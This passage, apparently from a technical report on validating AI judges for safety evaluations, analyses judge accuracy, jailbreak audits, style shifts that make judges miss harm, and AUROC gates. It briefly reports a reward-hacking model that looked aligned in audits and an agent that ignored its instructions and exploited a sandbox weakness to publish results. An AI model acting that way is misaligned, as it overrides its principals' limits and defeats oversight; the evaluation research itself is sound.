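A judge that ranks transcripts perfectly scores only 0.90 at separating the models when *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1. Every judge scores 0.5 when *p* equals *q*, as was roughly the case for self-promotion. A low score can therefore result from how the models behave rather than from errors by the judge.

A high figure can mislead too. Safety-stripped models may differ from ordinary ones in tone or length, or may leave out polite warnings, and a judge that responded to those differences could separate the models perfectly without recognising harm. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the scores depend on something other than the behaviour.

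Comparing whole suites is easier still. Suppose a judge catches only half of all positives and has an FPR of 5%. If the altered model shows the quirk in 80% of transcripts and the ordinary one in 5%, the judge flags 41% and 7% of them respectively. Fifty transcripts from each model are enough to tell the two apart. Passing this check is good evidence that Bloom's whole process responds to large differences in behaviour. But a judge that misses half of all positives can still pass, and the check can't support an estimate of how often an ordinary model misbehaves.

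When no labels exist, a separation test is much better than no test, because it can reveal that a judge is useless before anyone pays for human labels. Those labels are still necessary for a published rate.

### Agreement among judges

Human labels are expensive, but agreement between several models is not a reliable substitute, because the models can make the same mistakes. Two judges that miss the same 40% of positives and raise no false alarms agree on every transcript, yet both have a TPR of 60%. Disagreement is still useful because it sets a minimum error rate. If two yes/no judges differ on 10% of transcripts, one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

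In the astronomy pilot in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, every pair of models agreed more closely (kappas of 0.20 to 0.71) than any model did with a human. Two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the kappa between the human labellers. The models may have applied a clearer standard than the people did, or they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. The kappas are consistent with both explanations, and the human labels were too inconsistent to help decide between them.

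Using a different type of judge reduces the risk of shared biases but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a small safety classifier with a different origin. The two agreed most on the easy cases, where evaluators least needed a second opinion. On 1,175 responses to plain harmful requests, the judges agreed 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 responses from longer attacks, where the harmful content was often presented as fiction or role play, agreement on full compliance fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. Part of the gap arose because WildGuard also counts partial compliance as harmful. When Wang and colleagues counted it for both judges, kappa rose to 0.53.

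Wang and colleagues had also chosen their judge by comparing two models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored the same 190 responses and disagreed on 14, which only GPT-4o scored as full compliance. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 because it was more conservative and because GPT-4o was already serving as both attacker and target. Those are reasonable grounds, but the comparison shows only which judge is stricter. If GPT-4o had been right about those 14 responses, GPT-5.2 would have missed more than half of the cases of full compliance. Human labels were needed to show that this was unlikely.

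## Whether a validated judge stays accurate on new models and prompts

A validation set shows how accurate a judge was on the transcripts in that set. The judge's published rates are often based on different transcripts, such as a newer target model's answers to new prompts. Statisticians call this distribution shift.

Distribution shift is dangerous because a judge can label answers correctly by relying on a feature that only happens to correlate with the right label. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, imagine a labelled dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. Suppose no harmful answer contains one, and a judge flags every answer without an apology. It catches all the harmful answers and flags 20% of the safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the next target model refuses without apologising, the same judge flags all of that model's answers, and the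 AUROC falls to 0.50, a drop that nobody could predict from the original AUROC alone.

Real judges rely on more than one cue, so only measurement can show how much accuracy they lose.

### An audit of judges on jailbreak attempts

The most discouraging measurement comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026). *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which is a judge-reported rate.

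Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They tested these on four openly available models (a small and a large version of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B) using five methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, they explain, and labelling those would have used up the budget. Best-of-N alone can make 10,000 attempts per request.

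The labellers graded each output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They assessed whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and paid labellers did another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although the paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

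Only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs (22%) were labelled harmful. The paper gives the figure as 78%, but it appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642, so nearly four out of five of its flags were false alarms.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, chosen so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing would therefore be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On direct prompts, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

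A badly placed cut-off could cause low accuracy, so the researchers also plotted ROC curves. For JailJudge, one of the four judges, the AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Each of the 20 combinations of model and attack has about 137 outputs on average, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05 near an AUROC of 0.5. The true uncertainty is larger because all these outputs answer the same 100 requests. The lowest figure is compatible with guessing, so the paper overstates a small difference when it calls that figure worse than guessing. The highest is probably better than guessing, but still poor.

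### Judges that agree and are wrong

A panel of judges might seem to be a remedy. To measure how far the four agreed, Schwinn and colleagues used a concordance score based on entropy. If *p* is the share of judges that flag an output, then

concordance = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The agreement score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average agreement score was close to 1, but the judges were consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' ratings didn't clearly align them with the human ratings either.

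The four judges' errors also overlap. The paper reports that at most one judge was right on 971 of the 2,746 outputs in a balanced set, or 35%. If each judge were right 55% of the time and their mistakes were independent, this would happen on about 24% of outputs, or some 660.

More capable judges can share blind spots too. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found ten harmful responses that an automatic scorer had confidently passed as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful responses that the scorer was unsure about. Sending only the unsure cases to a second judge would therefore have left all ten confident mistakes in place, and sending every case to either of these models would have caught just one of them.

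### Correcting attack success by precision

False alarms especially distort results when an attack makes many attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each refusal, independently of the others. If the model refuses every time, the chance of at least one false flag is 63% after 1,000 attempts at a request and almost 100% after 10,000. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack could therefore appear to succeed on nearly every request even though the model never complied.

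Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. In their example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs the judge missed, so the result can be too low.

They also advise collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, five independent flags have a 71% chance of including at least one real success, compared with 22% for a single flag. But flags on the same request are unlikely to be independent. If a model always refuses a request in wording that confuses the judge, five flags are no better than one, and someone still has to read the outputs.

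The other proposed remedy is a benchmark of only the 41 requests that judges got right most often, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably too high because it was calculated with the same labels used to choose the requests. A benchmark that leaves out requests that are hard to judge also can't show how models respond to them.

### What labelling only flagged outputs does to the AUROC

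The paper's main claim is that judges in adversarial evaluations are on average no better than a coin flip, and the abstract of its ICML version still describes their performance as often near chance. But the sample contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. This creates verification bias, which can make a good AUROC look bad.

Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful outputs, 850 obvious refusals and 50 hard negatives, such as answers that sound compliant but contain nothing harmful. A judge ranks all the refusals below all the harmful outputs, but can't tell the hard negatives from the harmful outputs at all. On average, each harmful output ranks above all 850 refusals and half of the hard negatives, or 875 of the 900 harmless outputs, so the AUROC is 0.97. If another judge has already screened out the refusals, only the harmful outputs and the hard negatives remain, and the first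 judge, with the same scores, has an AUROC of 0.50.

In this example, the AUROC over all outputs is one minus half the share of negatives that are hard, so it rises with the number of easy refusals. Matching the 22% precision that Schwinn and colleagues found would require 355 hard negatives for every 100 harmful outputs. With 645 easy refusals as well, the overall AUROC would be 0.82, and with 3,195 it would be 0.95.

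A reader also can't assume that the true figure is high, because StrongREJECT may have missed harmful outputs and nobody labelled the outputs it didn't flag. If the 1,000 outputs came with another 25 harmful ones that the judges scored no higher than refusals, the AUROC would fall from 0.97 to 0.87. The audit's data fit a wide range of AUROCs over all outputs, and the paper doesn't establish where in that range the judges fall. The paper does acknowledge in an appendix that the filter affected a different result, the finding that outputs became no more harmful as the attacks progressed.

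The audit still shows that StrongREJECT's flags had low precision under these attacks, which is enough to undermine an attack success rate based on them. It also shows that four other judges were close to chance at separating its true flags from its false ones. If their mistakes had been unrelated to StrongREJECT's, the filter would not have changed their error rates, so either they are close to chance on everything or they share its mistakes. Other studies make the first explanation unlikely for at least two of them.

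In one of those studies, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses collected by using one attack on two Llama models. Only 48 were harmful. All eight automated evaluators judged the same 918 responses harmless. At most three of these were harmful, because one of the evaluators, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, missed only three harmful responses in total. The table shows four evaluators' AUROCs, calculated from their yes/no answers, first on all the responses and then without the 918, assuming that none of the 918 was harmful.

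| Evaluator | TPR | FPR | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, without the 918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Matching refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Removing the easy cases makes all four judges look worse, but three remain well above chance. These results are only loosely comparable with the coin-flip audit, because the negatives in the audit may be harder. StrongREJECT had misclassified all of those, while the negatives left here had been misclassified by at least one of eight evaluators. Still, Llama Guard 3, one of the judges in the audit, has an AUROC of 0.96 on a complete set of responses, which is far better than chance.

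### The same classifier on different outputs

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, cites the coin-flip audit as showing that accuracy drops when attacks, models and data change, and doesn't discuss its filter. Gao's own study avoids the problem by using 596 completions that already had labels from three people each, whichever way a judge had scored them. It compares HarmBench's classifier, a model trained specifically to detect harmful compliance, with three small general-purpose models that received a short grading prompt. Working back from the published rates, 270 of the completions (45.3%) were harmful, and the judges performed as follows:

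| Judge | TPR | FPR | Precision | Judge-reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 83.5% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 81.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 94.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 3.0% |

The same completions would give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Gao recommends the same precision correction as Schwinn and colleagues. It works well for the classifier, lowering the measured rate from 52.9% to 44.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, which is further from the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall.

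This comparison favours the classifier, because the completions come from the set its developers built to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the grading prompt, and the general-purpose models are far weaker than the judges large developers now use. The cut-off may partly explain the general-purpose models' low recall. Gao calculated a probability of harm for each completion but reported accuracy only for yes/no answers, so a lower cut-off might have caught many more harmful completions.

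If harmful outputs made up 5% of the total instead of 45%, the classifier's precision would fall from 83.5% to 24%, even with the same TPR and FPR. StrongREJECT is a different judge, but its 22% precision in the coin-flip audit could likewise result from harmful outputs being rare, without any loss of accuracy on new models or attacks. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs labels for unflagged outputs as well.

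A judge can also miss more harmful responses while its precision stays the same. On Wan and colleagues' responses, HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 82%, almost the same as in Gao's study, but it caught only 56% of the harmful responses, compared with 97% in Gao's. An audit of only its flagged outputs would have missed this drop.

The classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3. This made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, although the human labels show little difference between the two models. Fourteen of the 16 misses on Llama 3 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

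Some of these misses may come from a different definition of harm. Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly do damage, while the classifier requires an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were misinformation. It also flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, which looks like plain error, since 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A researcher who moves a judge to a new dataset therefore has to check both its accuracy and whether its definition of harm still fits.

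### Changes of style and wording

A judge's accuracy can differ between datasets for many reasons. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated one of them, style, by keeping the content of the answers the same. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from a public dataset and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time.

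Bullet points changed little, but stories caused three of the four judges to miss more harmful answers:

| Judge | Missed, original style | Missed, as stories | FPR, original style | FPR, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each rate comes from only 50 answers. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, too large a change to be luck. WildGuard's rose from 1 to 6, which would fall just short of conventional statistical significance even if no answer went from missed to caught.

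For the first three judges, false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that they became more lenient. The AUROC can barely change when this happens. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers in the original style and 70% in the stories, but under the equal-variance normal model its two pairs of rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81. The stories lowered its scores relative to the cut-off without much affecting their order. For the HarmBench classifier, the implied AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.85, so it became both more lenient and worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

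Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied how wording affects judges that choose the safer of two answers. They tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology but was otherwise identical, so a good judge should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy as safer, with a net preference of 97 percentage points. Command R, a model from Cohere, preferred the version without the apology by a net 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

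Nearly identical pairs exaggerate the apology's effect because the judge has little else to choose between. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to one model's answers, which moved that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers moved win rates by up to 29 points, while longer wording had hardly any effect. These shifts can easily exceed the difference between two versions of a model, and a new version can cause one just by apologising more or less often.

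The judges agreed with people on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more often were not reliably less sensitive to wording. Larger models matched human labels better than smaller ones in most families, but were not consistently more robust. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, did better than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and the order of the answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested models from 2024, so these effects may differ in size for newer judges. Their reason for testing wording separately from agreement still applies. If the safe answers in a validation set usually apologise, agreement with human labels can't show whether the judge has learned to recognise safety or apologies.

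Eiras and colleagues deliberately altered harmful outputs to mislead judges without removing the harm, as did Gao, and in the worst cases a judge missed every altered output. Training judges on many different rubrics may reduce the problem. Lim, Choi and Kim propose this in *Reliable to Expressive*, so that judges learn to apply the criteria they are given instead of memorising one template.

### Judges of emergent misalignment

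Research on emergent misalignment is an unusually severe test for judges because researchers have deliberately altered the target models. The term describes how a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers usually ask the altered model open-ended questions and have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

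The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes an attempt to reproduce one such result, for a model trained on risky financial advice. The original paper reported a rate of about 21.5%, with a version of GPT-4o as the judge that the blogger could no longer access. The blogger generated 400 new answers from the same model, and a later version of GPT-4o put the rate at 9.85%. Sampling error on that figure is about three points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Both the answers and the judge had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

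The blogger therefore kept the 400 new answers and changed only the judge:

| Judge | Answers counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The blogger labelled 100 of the answers by hand to find out which judge was most accurate, concentrating on disagreements and scores near the cut-off. GPT-4o had high precision against these labels but missed some positives. GPT-OSS flagged fewer answers, and Llama 3.1 8B flagged so few that it was almost useless at that cut-off. The blogger warns against treating the labels as ground truth, since they come from one person and a sample chosen for its difficulty. They are good evidence that the judges make these kinds of mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often the judges make them on ordinary answers. The blogger also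 says that the results don't refute emergent misalignment, which control experiments and other benchmarks also support.

The three judges might still rank the answers in much the same order. If so, giving each judge its own cut-off would bring the rates closer together. Human labels on a random sample of the answers would settle this.

The post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a student project at Georgia Tech and is mainly about false alarms. The students trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on harmless datasets and then tested it in the usual way, asking 48 questions 15 times each and using GPT-4o as the judge. The results appeared to show emergent misalignment, but when the students read the flagged answers, they found that many were merely odd. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about second-hand diving equipment with rambling, novelistic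 prose, and other models replied to ordinary questions with database queries.

Training had changed the target model's style, and the judge counted the new style as misalignment. The students then gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to ignore answers that merely imitated that data, and the measured rates fell. The students checked samples by hand but published no TPR or FPR, so the new instructions may also have made the judge miss some real cases. The dispute is also partly about definitions, since strange advice about diving equipment could be dangerous whether or not it counts as *emergent* misalignment.

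### Showing that accuracy carries over

Measuring a judge's TPR and FPR separately for each target model and each behaviour in the claim shows directly whether the judge is still accurate. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist jailbreaks, comes close to this. Its validation set has 600 human-labelled examples from four models and covers five kinds of harm. The judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall. The miss rate was similar for the two models that were easiest to jailbreak, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. It varied more by kind of harm, from 11.4% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology. The overall figure therefore understates the miss rate for biology, where a miss might matter most.

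Its method probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the evaluators rechecked only the labels on which the judge and the human disagreed. Even when the person rechecking can't see the earlier verdicts, this can only increase agreement, because nobody revisits the cases that both got wrong. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed labels as well would give an estimate of how many such cases there are.

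High average agreement can also hide a condition in which the judge is inaccurate. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement between Llama Guard 3 and two human raters on 97 completions, with a kappa of 0.90. But in one unusual control condition, the judge had put the attack success rate at 32.3%, and the human raters found far less compliance. The researchers could detect this only because they had sampled from every condition that supported one of their claims.

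Each of these samples should include outputs that the judge passed as well as ones it flagged. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) uses equal numbers of both in its audits of two judges. Agreement was 94% for one and 98% for the other, and every error was a false alarm, which implies precisions of 88% and 96%. The paper rightly adds that finding no misses in the audit doesn't prove there are none.

Validating every combination of model and behaviour can be expensive. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in TPR from 90% to 70% between two target models, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 62 positives from each model. Detecting a fall to 80% requires about 200 from each. Bloom's published results cover 16 models and four behaviours, or 64 combinations, so detecting even the larger fall would require nearly 4,000 positives. A developer with a smaller budget could start with the model and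 behaviour its main claim depends on, then add the models whose style differs most from those in the original validation set.

As a cheaper preliminary test, an evaluator can take transcripts that already have human labels, rewrite them in the new model's style and have the judge score them again. Eiras and colleagues found that the old labels nearly always remained correct after restyling, so people would need to check only a sample. If the judge's TPR drops, the evaluator learns of the problem before anyone labels new transcripts. Even if the TPR holds, the test covers only the change in style, and the new model may still misbehave in ways that the old transcripts don't contain.

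The amount of new labelling needed depends on what has changed. If a developer replaces the judge or edits its prompt, they can test the new judge on the existing transcripts and labels, provided that nobody used them to tune it. A new target model needs new transcripts and human labels for them. A new definition of the behaviour needs new labels even for the old transcripts, because the existing labels were based on the old definition.

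## Fixed cut-offs on accuracy as a gate

Once an evaluator has measured a judge's accuracy, someone has to decide whether it is high enough. The simplest way is to set a gate, a minimum accuracy that the judge must show before a claim may rest on its scores, such as an AUROC of 0.9 or 90% agreement with human labels. The argument for trusting a judge that passes an AUROC gate has five premises:

1. The judge ranks the validation transcripts much as the human labellers do.
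2. The human labels are right.
3. The cut-off gives a TPR and an FPR that suit the claim.
4. The transcripts behind the claim resemble the ones in the validation set.
5. The scenarios would bring the behaviour out if the target model were prone to it.

If all five premises hold, the claim can rest on the judge's scores. But an AUROC is evidence only for the first premise, that the rankings match. Careful labelling, error rates at the chosen cut-off and fresh labels for each new target model can support the next three. The premise about scenarios needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns transcripts that may not exist.

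### Scenarios that never bring the behaviour out

Suppose a model deceives users in only one of 50 kinds of situation, and does so half the time in that kind. An evaluator who writes scenarios for ten of the 50 kinds, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of leaving that kind out. Even a perfect judge would then find no deception, however many times the evaluator ran each scenario.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a model that they had deliberately trained on 80 tasks whose scoring could be cheated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) recounts that the model went on to misbehave well outside those tasks. Yet in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit and many of its standard evaluations, the model "overall appears as aligned as the initial checkpoint". That result alone doesn't show whether the scenarios failed to bring out the misbehaviour or the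 judge failed to recognise it. A validation set could reveal only the judge's failure, and only if it contained transcripts of that misbehaviour.

Some misbehaviour also needs more time than a short scenario allows. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, discusses an incident OpenAI reported, in which a long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed a public code repository's instructions to submit them there, and after about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox that let it do so. A model has no opportunity to do this in a five-turn conversation like Bloom's. Reynolds points out that the report does not include how often such incidents happen, so it is useful for designing scenarios but not for estimating a rate.

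Researchers can test scenarios by running them on a model known to have the behaviour. Bloom's check did this with ten planted quirks, and its scenarios clearly brought out nine of them. But a quirk written into a system prompt is probably easier to bring out than a tendency that a model picked up in training and acts on only in rare circumstances.

Reynolds recommends a written map of the situations that a claim covers, showing which ones have test items. Adding more items of a kind the benchmark already contains doesn't cover the situations that have none. Only two of the 18 items in Reynolds's own benchmark concern the work of AI agents, and both are single-turn, so the paper makes no claim about how agents behave over long tasks.

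How much this matters depends on how the claim is worded. The scenarios have to be good ones to support "The model doesn't do this", but not to support "The judge flagged none of the transcripts from these scenarios".

### Validation for a stated use

Reynolds argued in July 2026 that validation applies to a particular interpretation and use of a judge's results, not to the model itself, although people often speak of a "validated judge". For example, a judge's agreement with experts about whether a target model completed its task doesn't show that the judge can tell whether the target obeyed the right person. If the judge misses cases where the target obeyed the wrong person, its good record on task completion doesn't make up for that.

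Naboulsi's study provides an example, although it involves a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and not a judge. Naboulsi wanted to detect invented citations, but first required the probe to match published results at telling true statements from false ones. The probe passed with an AUROC of 0.947. On citations its AUROC was 0.434, which is no better than chance, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625. A probe of the same type trained on citations scored 0.886.

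Changing the definition of the behaviour can also invalidate an earlier pass. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges modified definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. A judge that passed a gate under one definition may therefore keep applying that definition after the evaluator has replaced it.

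A pass is informative only if the evaluator states which judge, prompt, definition of the behaviour, cut-off, target models and claim it applies to.

### Where the customary grades come from

Many medical papers grade AUROCs in steps of 0.1, and an evaluator could easily borrow one of these grades as a gate. On one popular scale, 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 excellent and 0.9 outstanding. *Frailty detection in older adults via fractal analysis of acceleration signals* uses this scale as a "rule of thumb", and a blog post, *Discrimination and calibration of models predicting risk*, calls it the "Hosmer-Lemeshow criteria". Both take it from Hosmer, Lemeshow and Sturdivant's textbook on logistic regression.

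Other papers use the same words for different AUROC values. An AUROC of 0.75 is acceptable on the textbook's scale, good in *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates*, and only fair in *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) quotes a scale that ranks "acceptable" below "fair".

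White and colleagues say that the grades have no clear origin or scientific basis, and attribute the boundaries to a preference for round numbers. None of these papers derives a grade from the consequences of a miss or a false alarm. They probably couldn't, because those consequences vary between uses and the AUROC doesn't specify a cut-off. Under the equal-variance normal model, at a 5% FPR, a judge with an AUROC of 0.7 catches 18% of positives, one with an AUROC of 0.8 catches 32%, and one that just earns the top grade catches less than 60%.

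The lactation paper considers costs when choosing a cut-off but not when grading the AUROC. A 2025 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence*, recommends reporting AUROC together with other measures, including net benefit, the cost-weighted measure described earlier. White and colleagues also cite a study that examined the labels in 58 papers and recommended reporting AUROCs without any. For a behaviour judge, a minimum accuracy worked out from the safety claim would be much easier to defend than a borrowed grade.

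### Round numbers as targets

Round numbers can also distort the results that researchers report. White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUROCs and confidence limits from 96,986 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. They sorted the AUROCs into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below, involving thousands of values.

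White and colleagues attribute this to "hacking", which includes reanalysing data until the AUROC passes a boundary and reporting only the best of many models. They say some researchers may do this unintentionally, believing it is standard practice. Journals that prefer impressive results could also contribute, but the pattern also appears in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact or novelty. The study can't identify which AUROCs are inflated, and nobody knows exactly what an undistorted distribution would look like. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for jumps at all three boundaries.

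A team that sets a gate for its own judge has similar opportunities. It can rewrite the judge's prompt and test again, drop transcripts on which the labellers disagreed, or keep adding labels until the figure is high enough. Each step can look reasonable on its own. The team can remove most of this freedom by publishing the gate, the measure and the sample size before anyone labels a transcript. It should also disclose how many judges and prompts it tried. White and colleagues recommend publishing protocols and sharing data and code, but warn that protocols don't entirely prevent researchers from changing an analysis later.

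Applying the gate to the lower confidence limit instead of the estimate may not stop people from aiming for the cut-off. White and colleagues found that confidence limits were generally distributed more smoothly than the estimates, which suggests that fewer researchers were trying to change them. But they also found unusually few lower limits between 0.54 and 0.55 and unusually many between 0.56 and 0.57. They suspect that some researchers adjusted their analyses to keep the interval away from 0.5.

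### A gate for a citation judge

Naboulsi studied whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more references. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a judge with web search classified the ones that the software couldn't confirm as real, fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi's preregistration, a public plan filed in May 2026, required at least 90% agreement with blind human labels before the judge's verdicts could be used at scale.

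The verdicts matched 48 of 50 human labels, or 96.0%, so the judge passed, but the lower bound of the 95% interval (86.5% to 98.9%) was below the cut-off. With the same rate of agreement on 100 citations, the lower bound would have been just above it.

A more serious weakness was that 88% of the 50 citations were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have scored 88%. That is only four fewer correct answers than the tested judge gave, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). If 88% of all citations were real, the useless judge would pass the 90% gate on 44% of random samples of 50.

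Naboulsi recognised the problem and ran another check on 150 citations from the main study, deliberately including more fabricated ones. The verdicts correctly identified 57 of 73 fabricated citations, a TPR of 78.1% (interval 67.3% to 86.0%). Accuracy after reweighting was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. The judge is clearly useful, but the process as a whole missed more than a fifth of the fabrications.

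Naboulsi rightly cautions that the fall from 96.0% to 71.9% isn't evidence of decline, because the two checks used different citations and the later one had stricter labelling rules. But the later check is the one that applies to the citations behind the study's findings, and 71.9% is far below the accuracy the original gate required. Naboulsi was also the only labeller, so neither check shows how much another expert would have agreed with the labels.

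Another gate in the study let the judge skip citations that the software had confirmed as real, provided no more than 8% of those confirmations were wrong. In a pilot using one commercial model, 4.3% were wrong, with an interval from 1.7% to 7.0%, so even the upper end was within the limit. In the main study, which used openly available models, a hand-check of 20 confirmations found that eight were wrong. A stricter limit would not have prevented this, because the new citations were unlike those in the pilot.

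The judge's behaviour also changed during the main study, in which it examined 31,980 citations. Partway through, it began to check less thoroughly and to call more citations fabricated (49%, up from 37%), though the mix of citations had barely changed. It later went back to checking as thoroughly as before but still called about half of the citations fabricated. A gate applied only before the study can't detect this drift. An evaluator can look for it by having the judge rescore some earlier transcripts at intervals, much as Naboulsi did with 500 citations after noticing the change.

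### Estimates and lower bounds

An evaluator can apply a 90% gate to the estimated agreement or to the lower end of its 95% interval. By the method that reproduces Naboulsi's interval, a judge with 50 labels passes on the estimate if it matches 45 of them, but must match all 50 to pass on the lower bound. With 200 labels, it needs 180 or 189. The table shows how often judges of different quality would pass:

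| True agreement | 50 labels, estimate | 50 labels, lower bound | 200 labels, estimate | 200 labels, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | under 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 62% | 0.5% | 56% | 2% |
| 95% | 96% | 8% | over 99% | 70% |

With 50 labels, a gate on estimated accuracy passes a judge that is 85% accurate more than a fifth of the time. If the team collects 50 new labels after each failure and tries again, the judge has a 52% chance of passing within three attempts. A gate on the lower bound almost eliminates these false passes, but with 50 labels it also rejects most judges that are accurate enough.

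Reynolds planned gates that required a lower bound to clear a fixed cut-off, but withdrew them before collecting the data. Those gates concerned the size of an effect on target models' behaviour, but the objection to them also applies to judges. Results that clear a strict gate are too high on average, because passing depends partly on luck. In the table, a judge with 50 labels passes on the lower bound only if it scores 100%, so a judge whose true agreement is 95% looks perfect whenever it passes. Reynolds now uses the old figures to plan how much data to collect, and bases decisions on the estimate, its uncertainty and the stated consequences of being wrong.

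This is a good reason not to publish the passing score as the judge's accuracy, but it doesn't justify passing more poor judges, which is usually the worse mistake when the claim is about safety. An evaluator can use the lower bound to decide whether the judge passes, then measure its accuracy on fresh labels and use the new figure to correct a published rate.

### What the gate should measure

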